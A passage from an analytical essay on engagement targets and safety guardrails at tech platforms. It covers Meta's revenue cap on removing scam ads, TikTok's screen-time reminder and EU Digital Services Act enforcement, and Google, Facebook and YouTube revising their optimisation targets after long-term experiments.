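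At Facebook and Instagram, leaders had ruled out fixes that would cause a "material" loss of engagement or growth, without defining "material". For the advertising system, Meta set a numerical limit on the revenue it could lose by removing scams. The limit worked like a guardrail metric in an A/B test, but the revenue it protected included the proceeds of fraud. The more revenue a scam brought Meta, the more of the allowance its removal used up. Meta could have limited only the revenue lost from honest advertisers, which would have discouraged careless bans without protecting income from scams.

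Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans partly support this. After a meeting with Zuckerberg in October 2024, executives aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, then to 6% in 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. The first cut, of 2.8 percentage points, would cost almost 19 times the 0.15% limit if nothing replaced the lost advertisements. So either executives expected replacements to recover most of the money, or the limit was less strict than it sounded. Even so, the manager presented the limit to the team as a constraint on its work.

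### Fines and gains

Staff expected regulators to fine Meta up to $1 billion over scam advertisements. According to a document from November 2024, Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from scam advertisements with "higher legal risk", which almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The same document recorded that Meta's leadership had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, instead of volunteering to vet advertisers more thoroughly. Stone denied that this was company policy.

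The advertisements earn Meta $7 billion a year, so they bring in $1 billion, the largest penalty it expected, in 52 days. If Meta leaves them up for three years and then pays that penalty, it keeps $20 billion of the $21 billion they earned.

This overstates the gain, since honest advertisers would fill some of the space. Let G be the yearly revenue from the scams, s the share that replacements would recover, T the number of years before a fine, q the chance of the fine and F its size. Leaving the scams up stops paying when

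q × F > (1 − s) × G × T

With G at $7 billion, the fine has to exceed these amounts:

| | Fine certain | One chance in four |
|---|---|---|
| One year, nothing replaced | $7 billion | $28 billion |
| One year, 80% replaced | $1.4 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Three years, nothing replaced | $21 billion | $84 billion |
| Three years, 80% replaced | $4.2 billion | $16.8 billion |

A $1 billion fine is too small in every case. The calculation leaves out the trust of users and honest advertisers, which Stone gave as Meta's reason for fighting fraud. Including it would lower the necessary fine, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

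The formula also assumes that Meta can avoid the fine by removing the scams. If Meta expects to be fined whatever it does, the fine gives it no reason to change, so a regulator has to make the penalty depend on what Meta does next.

### Taiwan's fine for each advertisement

In 2023 Taiwan passed a law requiring platforms to verify the identity of anyone advertising financial products. Meta asked for more time and then did not satisfy the regulators. In 2024 the regulators demanded that Meta verify all advertisers, and said they would fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran.

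At Meta's average rate, a scam advertisement shown a million times earns it about $1,300. Taiwan's fine is 140 times as much, so Meta would lose money on such advertisements even if regulators caught only one in a hundred. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed its profit in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta complied, and it paid only about $590,000 in 2025, for four violations, so the threat of fines influenced it far more than the fines it paid.

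Taiwan's government reported that investment scam advertisements fell by 96% and impersonation scams by 94%. The government had also built its own AI system to find them, so the declines cannot be attributed to advertiser verification alone. Meta's tests found that verification immediately cut scam advertisements by up to 29% in the places that required it.

When Meta blocked an unverified advertiser in Taiwan, its system showed the same advertisements more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Staff recorded that this recovered much of the revenue but also moved some of the harm to those countries. They concluded that only global verification would reduce scams rather than relocate them.

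### The alternatives Meta turned down

Google had announced in 2020 that it would gradually verify every advertiser. Meta's staff thought their company could verify all advertisers in any country within six weeks. They estimated this would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of Meta's total revenue in lost sales to advertisers who would not or could not pass verification. On 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion, the first year could have cost almost $10 billion. This was more than Meta earned from the higher-risk scams, because many unverified advertisers were not running scams.

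In November 2024, staff proposed a goal of verifying all advertisers and planned to announce it in 2025. Leaders postponed the announcement and then cancelled it, for reasons not given in the documents. Meta instead prepared a "playbook" for delaying mandatory verification. One tactic came from Japan, where officials judged Meta by searching its public ad library. Staff ran the same searches and deleted the scams they found, partly to make them "not findable" for regulators and journalists. Stone replied, correctly, that this also removed the scams from the platforms. But it improved the measure officials were using far more than it reduced fraud overall. Japan did not require verification.

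Meta's clearest refusal to give up scam revenue involved Chinese companies, which can advertise to people abroad. In 2024 they brought Meta more than $18 billion, about 19% of it from scams and other banned content. A special team cut that share to 9% in the second half of the year, a reduction worth about $1.8 billion in annual revenue, based on 2024 sales. After a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause, and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to 16%.

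Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure but told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. Reuters could not establish what Zuckerberg had said. But in May 2025, when a staff member asked whether Meta would punish the large Chinese agencies behind a new wave of violations, a colleague answered that "the revenue impact is too high". Safety staff proposed closing a few of the worst accounts, but first wanted to check that the advertising growth team would not object.

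The explanation that leaders knew of the harm and chose profit fits these records better than it fits anything from Facebook's dispute over MSI. Staff had estimated the cost of the alternative, leaders rejected it, and Meta adopted it in Taiwan once refusing became more expensive. Honest doubt about the size of the problem may explain a cautious cut-off, but not the closing of a team that had halved the problem in six months.

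### Lawsuits and rule changes in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that verified advertisers would bring in 90% of its advertising revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. The rest would come from low-risk businesses such as local ice cream shops. The new policy is close to the plan Meta's leaders had cancelled, and Meta announced it four months after the first Reuters article. Publicity probably contributed to the decision, though Meta did not cite it and the share had already risen from 55% in 2024. Meta also reported removing 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone complained.

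California's Santa Clara County sued Meta over scam advertising in May, and Rhode Island became the first state to do so on 22 October. The state alleges that Meta helped advertisers design scams and find vulnerable people (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). It wants Meta to give up its gains as well as pay penalties (Horwitz and Paul, 2026, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*). Meta called the suit "unfounded".

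*Meta sued over crypto fraud* (Kitson, 2026) describes a class action in which three Americans who lost money to cryptocurrency scams make a similar accusation. The claim that Meta helped create the advertisements could weaken its defence under Section 230. In one test, a Reuters reporter placed an advertisement promising returns of 10% a week, and Meta's software suggested adding the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Meta has invoked Section 230 against a suit by the Consumer Federation of America, which disputes that the law gives Meta such broad immunity (*Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads*, MediaPost, 2026). In another case, Meta has argued that its terms of service never promised the "impossible task" of keeping all misleading content from users (*Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, MediaPost, 2026).

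None of these suits is known to have changed the 95% cut-off or the revenue cap. Meta has not announced a new cut-off or published the limit that now applies to its enforcement team. Verifying more advertisers could reduce fraud without changing the cut-off or the cap, because it stops some scammers before the model assesses them.

The suits may still change what Meta expects to pay. The day before Rhode Island sued, a New Mexico judge ordered the company to pay $25 billion in a separate case about users' privacy, 25 times the most it had expected to pay over scam advertisements.

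On 3 December the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had broken the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for leaving the risk from scam ads largely unchanged through four annual assessments, and asks for measures such as advertiser verification. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026).

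If the Commission confirms them, it can fine Meta up to 6% of worldwide revenue, or more than $12 billion. The maximum fine would exceed the estimated first-year cost of verifying every advertiser in the world. It would also exceed one year of Meta's revenue from higher-risk scams, but not two. The Commission opened its investigation in April 2024.

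## TikTok's time-in-app target and European enforcement

The European Commission may fine Meta over scam advertisements under the Digital Services Act. The same law covers how a platform designs its feed, and the Commission has twice used it against features that keep people watching TikTok. It took 105 days to get rid of one, a scheme that paid people to watch videos. Its case over the main app began earlier, in February 2024, and still had no final decision in mid-November 2026.

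TikTok belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. A ranking system fills its For You feed with a continuous stream of short videos, mostly by strangers. The company sells advertising, so it earns more when people stay longer. This business model "encourages optimization for time spent in the app", according to an internal TikTok document quoted in the Hawai‘i Attorney General's *Complaint; Summons* (2025).

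### What TikTok measured

Fourteen American attorneys general investigated TikTok for more than two years and sued it in October 2024. Kentucky's office blacked out large parts of its complaint so badly that journalists could copy and read the hidden text. Kentucky Public Radio published extracts in *AG Coleman sues TikTok* (2024), and a judge then sealed the complaint at the state's request. The hidden text was mostly the state's own summaries and short quotations. Court filings in other lawsuits, made public from late 2025, included some of TikTok's charts. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares these charts with the company's reports to European regulators.

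TikTok tracked by age group how long people stayed, how many opened the app each day and how many came back. Users it believed to be under 15 averaged 1.74 hours a day, compared with 1.24 hours for those aged 18 to 24. A tenth of users aged 13 to 17 spent more than four hours. TikTok labelled use of six hours or more, the top 1%, "objective harmful usage". It also found that 19% of users aged 13 to 15, and 25% of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m.

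These percentages are more reliable than some of the head counts in the same lawsuits. One of the plaintiffs' experts wrote that 13% of American minors on TikTok, nearly 9 million, used it for more than 3.5 hours a day. That implies about 69 million users under 18, or almost every child in the country.

TikTok's staff identified a "habit moment", which new users reach when they watch 260 videos in their first week, according to the Associated Press' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. Kentucky concluded that an average user is likely to become addicted in under 35 minutes, which assumes that every video lasts 8 seconds (260 × 8 seconds is 34.7 minutes). At 30 seconds each, 260 videos take 2 hours 10 minutes, only a little more than the average teenager spends on the app in a day.

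Kentucky chose the word "addicted", while TikTok used the figure in presentations about retaining users. The figure may only identify people who watched a lot because they already liked the app. Other internal research addressed harm more directly. A group called TikTank reported that compulsive use was "rampant", and TikTok's research found that such use was correlated with anxiety and lost sleep, but did not establish that it caused them.

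*States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that staff also tested which videos the ranking would show them. One employee followed several accounts devoted to pain and sadness, and within 20 minutes the feed had filled with negative videos. Another noticed many videos that mentioned suicide. TikTok considered having more people label videos but noted that this "requires large human efforts".

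TikTok was able to change its feed for other reasons. Kentucky alleges that the company changed the algorithm to show fewer "not attractive subjects" after an internal report said there were too many.

### The 60-minute reminder

In March 2023 TikTok introduced a daily screen-time limit of 60 minutes for minors, switched on by default. It was really a reminder, because users could easily dismiss it or turn it off. TikTok tested its effect on teenagers' average use, and the results can be compared with two limits that the company had set on how much time such tools could cost it:

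| | Minutes a day |
|---|---|
| Before the reminder | 108.5 |
| With the reminder | 107 |
| If use had fallen by 5% | 103.1 |
| If use had fallen by 10% | 97.7 |

TikTok's head of research and development wrote that the company could accept a 5% drop in "stay time" among groups such as minors and excessive users. Chapman and Steinberg describe this limit as a guardrail metric. The Associated Press reports that a 10% fall would have led TikTok to "revisit the design" of the reminder. The company may have relaxed its limit over time, or used different limits for different purposes.

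The reminder reduced use by 1.4%, far less than either limit allowed. TikTok had planned to reconsider the reminder if it reduced use too much, but had no similar plan if it had little effect. Kentucky says the drop was much smaller than TikTok had expected, yet the company did not try to make the tool more effective.

TikTok's three measures of success for the tool help explain this. None was a reduction in teenagers' screen time, and the first was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." The reminder could meet these measures without changing anyone's habits, so the test result gave the team no reason to improve it.

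The 5% guardrail would also have restricted a stronger tool. Someone who watches for six hours a day would have to cut down by 42% to reach 3.5 hours, the level above which TikTok considered daytime use "unbalanced". Because the limit applied to a group's average, a tool could have produced this reduction in about one in eight such users, with no effect on the rest, before the average fell by 5%. One employee warned that the affected users also saw advertisements and that reducing their time could reduce revenue.

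A senior executive, Zhu Wenjia, approved the reminder only on condition that its effect on TikTok's "core metrics" was minimal, according to Kentucky. Like Meta's leaders, who capped the revenue the company could lose by removing scams, TikTok's leaders had decided in advance how much a safety measure could hurt the business. This points more to a deliberate choice than to a warning that didn't reach them, although the public record doesn't show whether Zhu had seen the research on compulsive use.

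TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He pointed to safeguards TikTok had introduced voluntarily, including default time limits and private accounts for under-16s. His objection is fair where the state relies on a single remark by an unnamed employee. TikTok's tools may also be more effective than they appeared in the reminder test. A plaintiffs' expert cites A/B tests in which screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends, though those tests may have covered other tools or heavier users.

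His objection is weaker against the test results and the guardrail. TikTok has the full documents and could publish them. Kentucky's case is going ahead because a state court refused to dismiss it, according to State AG Report's *TikTok Can't Scroll Past Kentucky's Lawsuit*. The ruling only allows the state to try to prove its allegations.

### How the Digital Services Act reaches design

The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms responsible for risks that come from their design. This lets it address a feed full of sad videos, which a law about illegal content would do little about, since each video is lawful and may even help someone. The Act applies its strictest rules to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission put TikTok in this category on 25 April 2023, according to the University of Luxembourg's *TikTok under the DSA* (2026).

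Article 34 requires these platforms to assess "systemic risks" every year, including risks to minors and to physical and mental health. They must consider how their recommender systems, the Act's term for ranking systems, affect those risks. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce them, which can include changing the ranking. Independent auditors check whether platforms comply.

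*The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts ByteDance's maximum fine, 6% of turnover, at about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in revenue it reportedly hoped to earn in 2025. That is about four-fifths of the reported 2024 revenue of TikTok's American company. If a company disobeys a decision, the Commission can add up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about $25 million a day for ByteDance. Like the cap on Wells Fargo's growth, a daily penalty costs a company more the longer it waits to comply.

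The Commission has so far stayed well below these limits. It fined X €120 million under the Act (Daher, 2026, *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings*), in a case that did not concern X's ranking.

The law's main weakness is that each platform writes the first assessment of its own risks. Chapman and Steinberg found that TikTok and Meta listed many safety features in their reports but gave little evidence that the features worked. For instance, TikTok reported that 2,619,937 people in the EU had filtered out keywords or hashtags, without saying whether this had reduced anyone's exposure to harmful videos.

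### TikTok Lite's rewards for watching

In April 2024 TikTok launched a smaller version of its app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. To raise its engagement metrics, TikTok gave adults points for watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers.

The Act requires a platform to assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. The Commission asked TikTok for its assessment and did not receive it by the deadline. On 22 April it opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards while it investigated. TikTok suspended them two days later.

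TikTok then offered to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to get around this promise by launching another. On 5 August the Commission made these commitments binding, so breaching them would violate the Act and could lead to a fine. It closed the case without fining TikTok or finding that it had broken the law.

The scheme was unusually easy to give up, for reasons that don't apply to TikTok's main feed. It was new, ran in only two EU countries and was separate from that feed, so few of TikTok's forecasts or teams could have depended on it. The Commission also didn't have to prove that the rewards had already harmed anyone, because TikTok had failed to produce an assessment on time.

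### The case against the main app

In the case over the main app, three sets of preliminary findings concern its design or the protection of minors:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 19 February 2024 | The Commission opens its investigation |
| 6 February 2026 | Preliminary findings on addictive design |
| July 2026 | Preliminary findings on the protection of minors |
| 6 November 2026 | Preliminary findings on "rabbit holes" in the For You feed |

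The European Commission's February findings, described in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), cover infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised ranking. The Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos can put users on "autopilot". It said TikTok's assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night. The internal figures released in the United States show that TikTok could measure night-time use.

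The Commission also thought TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss, which fits the results of the reminder test. It wanted TikTok to phase out infinite scroll, add effective breaks, including at night, and change its ranking. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said it would challenge them.

Preliminary findings do not oblige a company to change anything. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators, according to IT-Online. The Commission can issue a final decision and a fine only after these steps. TikTok could also offer commitments, as it did over TikTok Lite.

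The November findings relate most closely to the ranking target. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of that kind the feed recommends, even if the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Users may have little control over this. Loupia (2026) writes in *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* that TikTok can keep recommending weight-loss videos after someone taps "not interested".

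TikTok's "dispersion" models are supposed to space out similar videos that break no rule but may be harmful in large numbers. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) found that TikTok did not state in its 2025 risk report how much repetition these models allow. TikTok rated the overall risk from engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its evidence included the number of videos it had removed for breaking rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges.

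As Isola points out, the number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok does not remove. It would be the same whether the models cut the sad videos in a teenager's feed from 40 a day to 20 or left all 40.

TikTok may have better evidence. It announced tests of this approach in late 2021 and reportedly ran an experiment in which some users did not get the protection. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment* describes American senators' objections. Withholding a safeguard without telling anyone is troubling, but comparing the two groups is also the best way to learn whether the safeguard works. Unlike an outside critic, the Commission can demand such data.

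There is no public sign that TikTok has stopped ranking videos by predicted engagement. On 6 November, the Commission described a feed that still recommends more of whatever a user interacts with. On 16 November, Dittmer (2026) still described the rabbit-hole findings as preliminary in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* and called for binding rules on design.

A final decision would have to define the change precisely. The New Mexico judge refused to order changes to Meta's ranking partly because the state's requests were vague, and the phrase "adapting its recommender system" is no clearer. Isola suggests measuring whether safeguards reduce how often, and for how long, users receive runs of harmful videos. The Commission could limit such runs for minors and require TikTok to report its results against that limit. This would constrain the engagement target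 without replacing it. Unless the limit applied only to minors and a few sensitive topics, it would also affect adults who enjoy a feed devoted to one subject.

European regulators also face fewer legal constraints than American judges, since neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment applies to them. A European decision against TikTok would influence other companies with similar feeds. But it would not by itself trigger the stricter terms in Meta's American settlement, which depend on what TikTok and other rivals do in the United States.

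### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the Act requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling (automated analysis of a person's behaviour or characteristics). Since August 2023, Europeans have been able to switch off personalisation in TikTok's For You feed and see videos that are popular locally or worldwide instead.

A feed without profiling removes the feedback loop in which one sad video leads to many more. But popularity is also a form of engagement, so such a feed can still favour whatever keeps the most people watching. The rule therefore restricts the data a platform may use more than the target it may pursue.

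New York and California go further for minors by making a feed without profiling the default:

| | European Union | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | All users of the largest platforms | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Default feed | Personalised | Not personalised | Not personalised |
| Who can change it | The user | A parent | A parent |

Both states allow a feed from accounts the minor follows. New York passed its law in June 2024, but the restrictions take effect only 180 days after the attorney general finalises the rules. She published a draft in September 2025. California's law, also from 2024, at first covers only users whom a company knows to be minors. From January 2027, companies must take reasonable steps to establish users' ages.

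The California law has been tested more fully in court. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, argued that it violated the First Amendment. In September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block the restrictions on feeds, because NetChoice had not shown that personalised feeds in general are a form of expression, which depends on how each feed works. Meta, Google and TikTok filed their own lawsuits that November. The court did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default. The New Mexico judge later restricted Meta's like counts but left its ranking alone, so American law on this question is far from settled.

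There is little evidence on how many people choose a feed without profiling. The closest guide is how many use TikTok's other settings. By March 2025, 2.6 million Europeans had filtered keywords or hashtags, which is about 1.5% of the 169.7 million monthly EU users reported in Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok tops 200 million monthly users in Europe*. Between January 2024 and January 2025, about 1.5% of users turned on screen-time breaks and 0.7% to 1.8% turned on sleep reminders. The daily reminder, which is on by default, had an adoption rate of 77% to 91%.

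An optional feed without profiling will therefore probably attract few users unless TikTok promotes it. Making it the default would reach many more, although parents may routinely agree to restore personalisation if their children ask. Reaching users is not enough to reduce their time in the app much, since the reminder cut it by only a minute and a half a day. Changing the feed is likely to have a larger effect. TikTok users mostly watch videos by strangers, chosen by the ranking system, so TikTok could lose more of their time than Instagram lost in its test of a chronological feed. That gives TikTok a stronger commercial reason than Instagram has to resist such a default.

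## Targets that companies revised themselves: Google search ads, Facebook notifications and YouTube watch time

Before TikTok's managers tested a safety tool, they decided how much viewing time they were willing to lose. Google, Facebook and YouTube have each, at least once, accepted an early loss from a change, found that the loss shrank or disappeared, and revised what they optimised. No court or regulator ordered them to. Companies choose which experiments to publish, so these cases can't show how often this happens.

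### How Google measured users learning to ignore advertisements

Google earns money when people click the ads on its search pages, so showing more ads will often raise revenue in a short test. But someone who clicks on several useless ads may stop looking at ads altogether, which Google's staff called ads blindness. Good ads can have the opposite effect, which the staff called sightedness.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains why these habits are hard to measure. People who see more advertisements for several months click differently both because they have more advertisements to click on and because their habits have changed. The first effect is usually much larger, and it shifts with the seasons and with other updates to the system, which makes the second hard to detect. The researchers found it basically impossible to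 separate the two with statistical modelling, so they changed the experiment.

One of their designs adds a final stage in which both groups see the same advertisements again. Any remaining difference between the groups must come from what people learned earlier. The drawback is that the result comes only at the end, often after several months.

Their other design gives results every day. Google keeps one group on the new page for months. Each day it also shows the new page to a fresh random group that normally sees the old one. Suppose the long-term group clicks on 9 of every 1,000 advertisements and the fresh group clicks on 10. Both groups see the same page on the same day, so the 10% gap is the effect of experience with the new page.

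Google tracked how users responded to ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements. Users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the quality of the advertisements people had already seen or clicked on caused this shift. They judged quality by the advertisement's relevance and the page it led to.

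A typical study took about three months, too long to repeat for every proposal, so the researchers used the finished studies to build a simple model that predicts the long-term effect from quality measures available in a short test. Google put this prediction into its launch criterion, the measure it uses to decide whether a change has succeeded. In 2011 it also changed the auction that selects ads, to account for the long-term effect of showing each one. On phones, it cut the number of ads by about 50% over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for users and the business.

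Google was still optimising revenue, but over a longer period. It included user satisfaction in the criterion because satisfaction predicted future clicks. The criterion could still miss harm that doesn't put people off clicking, such as the harm from a persuasive advertisement for a bad loan. The experiments also could not measure how advertisers would react.

The cut on phones may not have been permanent. Search Engine Land's *The Early Impact Of Google Adding More Ads To Mobile SERPs* describes Google showing a third ad on some phone searches, and perhaps showing ads on a larger share of searches. Users also don't always benefit from seeing fewer ads. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment in which a search engine removed some ads from people's results, and their use of it fell gradually and stayed lower. This fits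 Google's finding that quality matters, since a relevant ad can be a useful search result.

### How a change can win a two-week test and lose over a year

Suppose a search company adds advertisements to each page, and revenue immediately rises by 8%. The new advertisements are poor, so users eventually become 15% less willing to click on any advertisement. If they learn along an exponential curve, as Google's users did, revenue after t weeks, as a multiple of what the old page would have earned, is

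1.08 × (1 − 0.15 × (1 − e^(−t/10)))

The 10 sets the speed of learning. After ten weeks, users have made about 63% of the eventual change.

| Weeks after launch | Willingness to click | Revenue compared with the old page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +8.0% |
| 2 | 97.3% | +5.1% |
| 7 | 92.4% | −0.2% |
| 26 | 86.1% | −7.0% |
| 52 | 85.1% | −8.1% |

In a two-week test, revenue rises by an average of 6.5%, so the company launches the change. Revenue falls below the old level in the seventh week, and over the year the company earns 5.1% less than it would have with the old page. With a model like Google's, the company could have predicted this loss from the poor quality of the new advertisements and cancelled the launch at the end of the test.

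A small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion. If users became only 5% less willing to click, the new page would still earn 2.6% more in the long run, so longer measurement would show that annoying users is profitable.

Other companies have found similar delays. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) designed experiments to follow how members' behaviour changes as they see different advertisements, because revenue and engagement often conflict. In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied almost 35 million listeners of the music service Pandora, divided into nine groups that heard different numbers of advertisements for 21 months. The group with the most advertisements heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report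 in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that the effects after a year could be more than double those at two months.

### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

A notification can bring someone back to an app within seconds, so a short test tends to favour sending more. Facebook tried sending one group of users only the few most relevant notifications. One way it chose them was to predict which notifications users would rate five out of five in a survey.

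Use of Facebook fell at first. The analysts suspected that more satisfied users would eventually come back more often, so they kept the experiment running for a year. Use slowly recovered, then rose above that of people who received the normal number of notifications. According to *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog entry that quotes the analysts' account, Facebook appears to have put the finding into practice. Sigerson and colleagues describe the same pattern in time spent, but neither account gives the size of the early loss or the later gain.

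Instagram found a way to send fewer notifications without waiting a year. Its older model predicted whether someone would click on a notification, but people who were about to open the app anyway may click on one that made no difference. Meta (2022) describes a newer model that estimates how much each notification changes what a user does. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications and saw no decline in engagement. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that after the company began to penalise repetitive notifications, it sent significantly fewer still, and users clicked on a larger share of them.

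These changes probably made the apps less irritating, but Meta still judged them by engagement. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the likelihood of a click among the system's predictions. Meta also kept using notifications in ways its own research had questioned. Bridgette Norring (2026), a campaigner whose son died after buying a counterfeit pill through Snapchat, gave a Senate subcommittee a selection of internal documents from several technology companies. In one Meta document, 21% of American teenagers who used the app each week said notifications made it harder to manage their time there, and 32% said the number of notifications could be overwhelming. Instagram only began silencing teenagers' notifications overnight by default in 2024, two years after Facebook's analysts published their result.

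### How often long experiments overturn short ones

Despite the Google and Facebook results, people who run short tests mostly don't think they routinely mislead companies. At a workshop held by Sigerson and colleagues, 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities largely agreed that a longer test seldom turns a gain into a loss or the reverse. In 95% of 200 Netflix experiments, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result had reversed.

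The effect of a product change often grows or shrinks over time. When Pinterest added badges to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7%, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. On social media, a ranking change takes around a month to have half its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its full size exponentially, a two-week test would detect less than a third of it.

Participants named three kinds of change that reverse more often:

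- changes to measures of content quality or relevance;
- aggressive attempts to make money from players of online games;
- some experiments with prices.

When Microsoft deliberately made the results of its search engine, Bing, less relevant, people had to search more to complete the same task. A company that measured success by the number of searches would have seen an improvement, but users gradually lost confidence in Bing and came back less often.

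The evidence that reversals are rare has gaps. Teams usually stop experiments that start very badly, so few people learn whether the results would have recovered. Long experiments are expensive, and companies tend to save them for their most important changes. Two months may also be too short to show a reversal, since Facebook's gain from fewer notifications took about a year to appear. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce.

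Still, companies with over 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to 100,000 or more experiments a year, and they could not run each one for a year. If reversals are rare, most targets that earn money in a two-week test will keep earning it. Many of the harms of engagement ranking come from the quality of what people see, and changes that improve that quality are the ones longer tests are most likely to save from rejection.

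### What other ranking signals cost

A platform can rank posts by signals other than engagement, such as a quality score, users' survey answers about particular posts, or their requests to see less of something. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that abandoning predicted engagement altogether reduces use. Twitter users whom the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In one Facebook experiment, a roughly chronological feed reduced time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the experiment ended. The much larger fall in Facebook's three-month experiment of 2020 suggests that the loss of use grows with time.

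Companies give up much less when they add other signals to an engagement formula. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues organised were already using surveys about individual posts. Since few people answer, a model has to predict what everyone else would say. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predictions and real answers, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Even such weak signals can help. When Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%.

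Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, meaning that users kept coming back. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this. They also warned that survey answers depend on how the questions are worded, and that staff can try different questions until they find an innocuous one they can use to justify demoting content they already wanted to demote.

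*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* found that alternative rankings changed daily use only slightly over six months, lowering it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit and raising it by 0.32 minutes on X. Six months is long enough for most people to adjust, so these are probably close to the lasting effects for computer users. The experiment could not change feeds on phones. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences, so a ranking that reduces hostility may not please users.

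Users' responses to a remedy can also change what a ranking system recommends. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that, between 1 and 5 a.m., promoted videos of celebrities urging viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75%, and total use by 2.18%. Viewers' responses to the videos showed that some liked celebrities more than the system had estimated, so it recommended more celebrity videos, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

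### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube changed its main target from clicks to watch time in 2012. Recommending videos that people were likely to click on had rewarded misleading titles and, as YouTube put it, "cleavage thumbnails". The new system favoured videos that increased the total time someone spent watching, including time spent on later videos. *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, a personal blog, says the employee Cristos Goodrow argued for the change for six months before it went ahead that March.

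Clicks fell, as YouTube expected. Softpedia reported that views had fallen since January while the average time per view rose from 3.39 to 3.95 minutes. It thought total time on the site was down, but YouTube said that viewing time had risen immediately. Cunningham and colleagues report that retention rose in the long term. YouTube also expected the change to earn its partners more revenue, and advertisers had little desire to appear beside the videos that the click target had favored.

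Watch time was a better proxy than clicks, because people rarely spend ten minutes on a video that has tricked them. But YouTube treated it as more than a proxy, writing in the same announcement that if people watched more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". This is close to surrogation, since people can also keep watching something that upsets them or keeps them awake.

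In the autumn of 2012, YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, according to Efrati's *YouTube Revenue Lags Forecasts as Competition Mounts*. That was about a fifth of all the time people spent watching television. Viewers then watched about 4 billion hours a month on YouTube, or 130 million a day, so viewing had to grow to about seven and a half times that level in four years. Susan Wojcicki, who took over in 2014, later called the goal a "North Star" for the company's engineers, as quoted by MediaPost. YouTube announced in *You know what’s cool?* that it had reached the goal.

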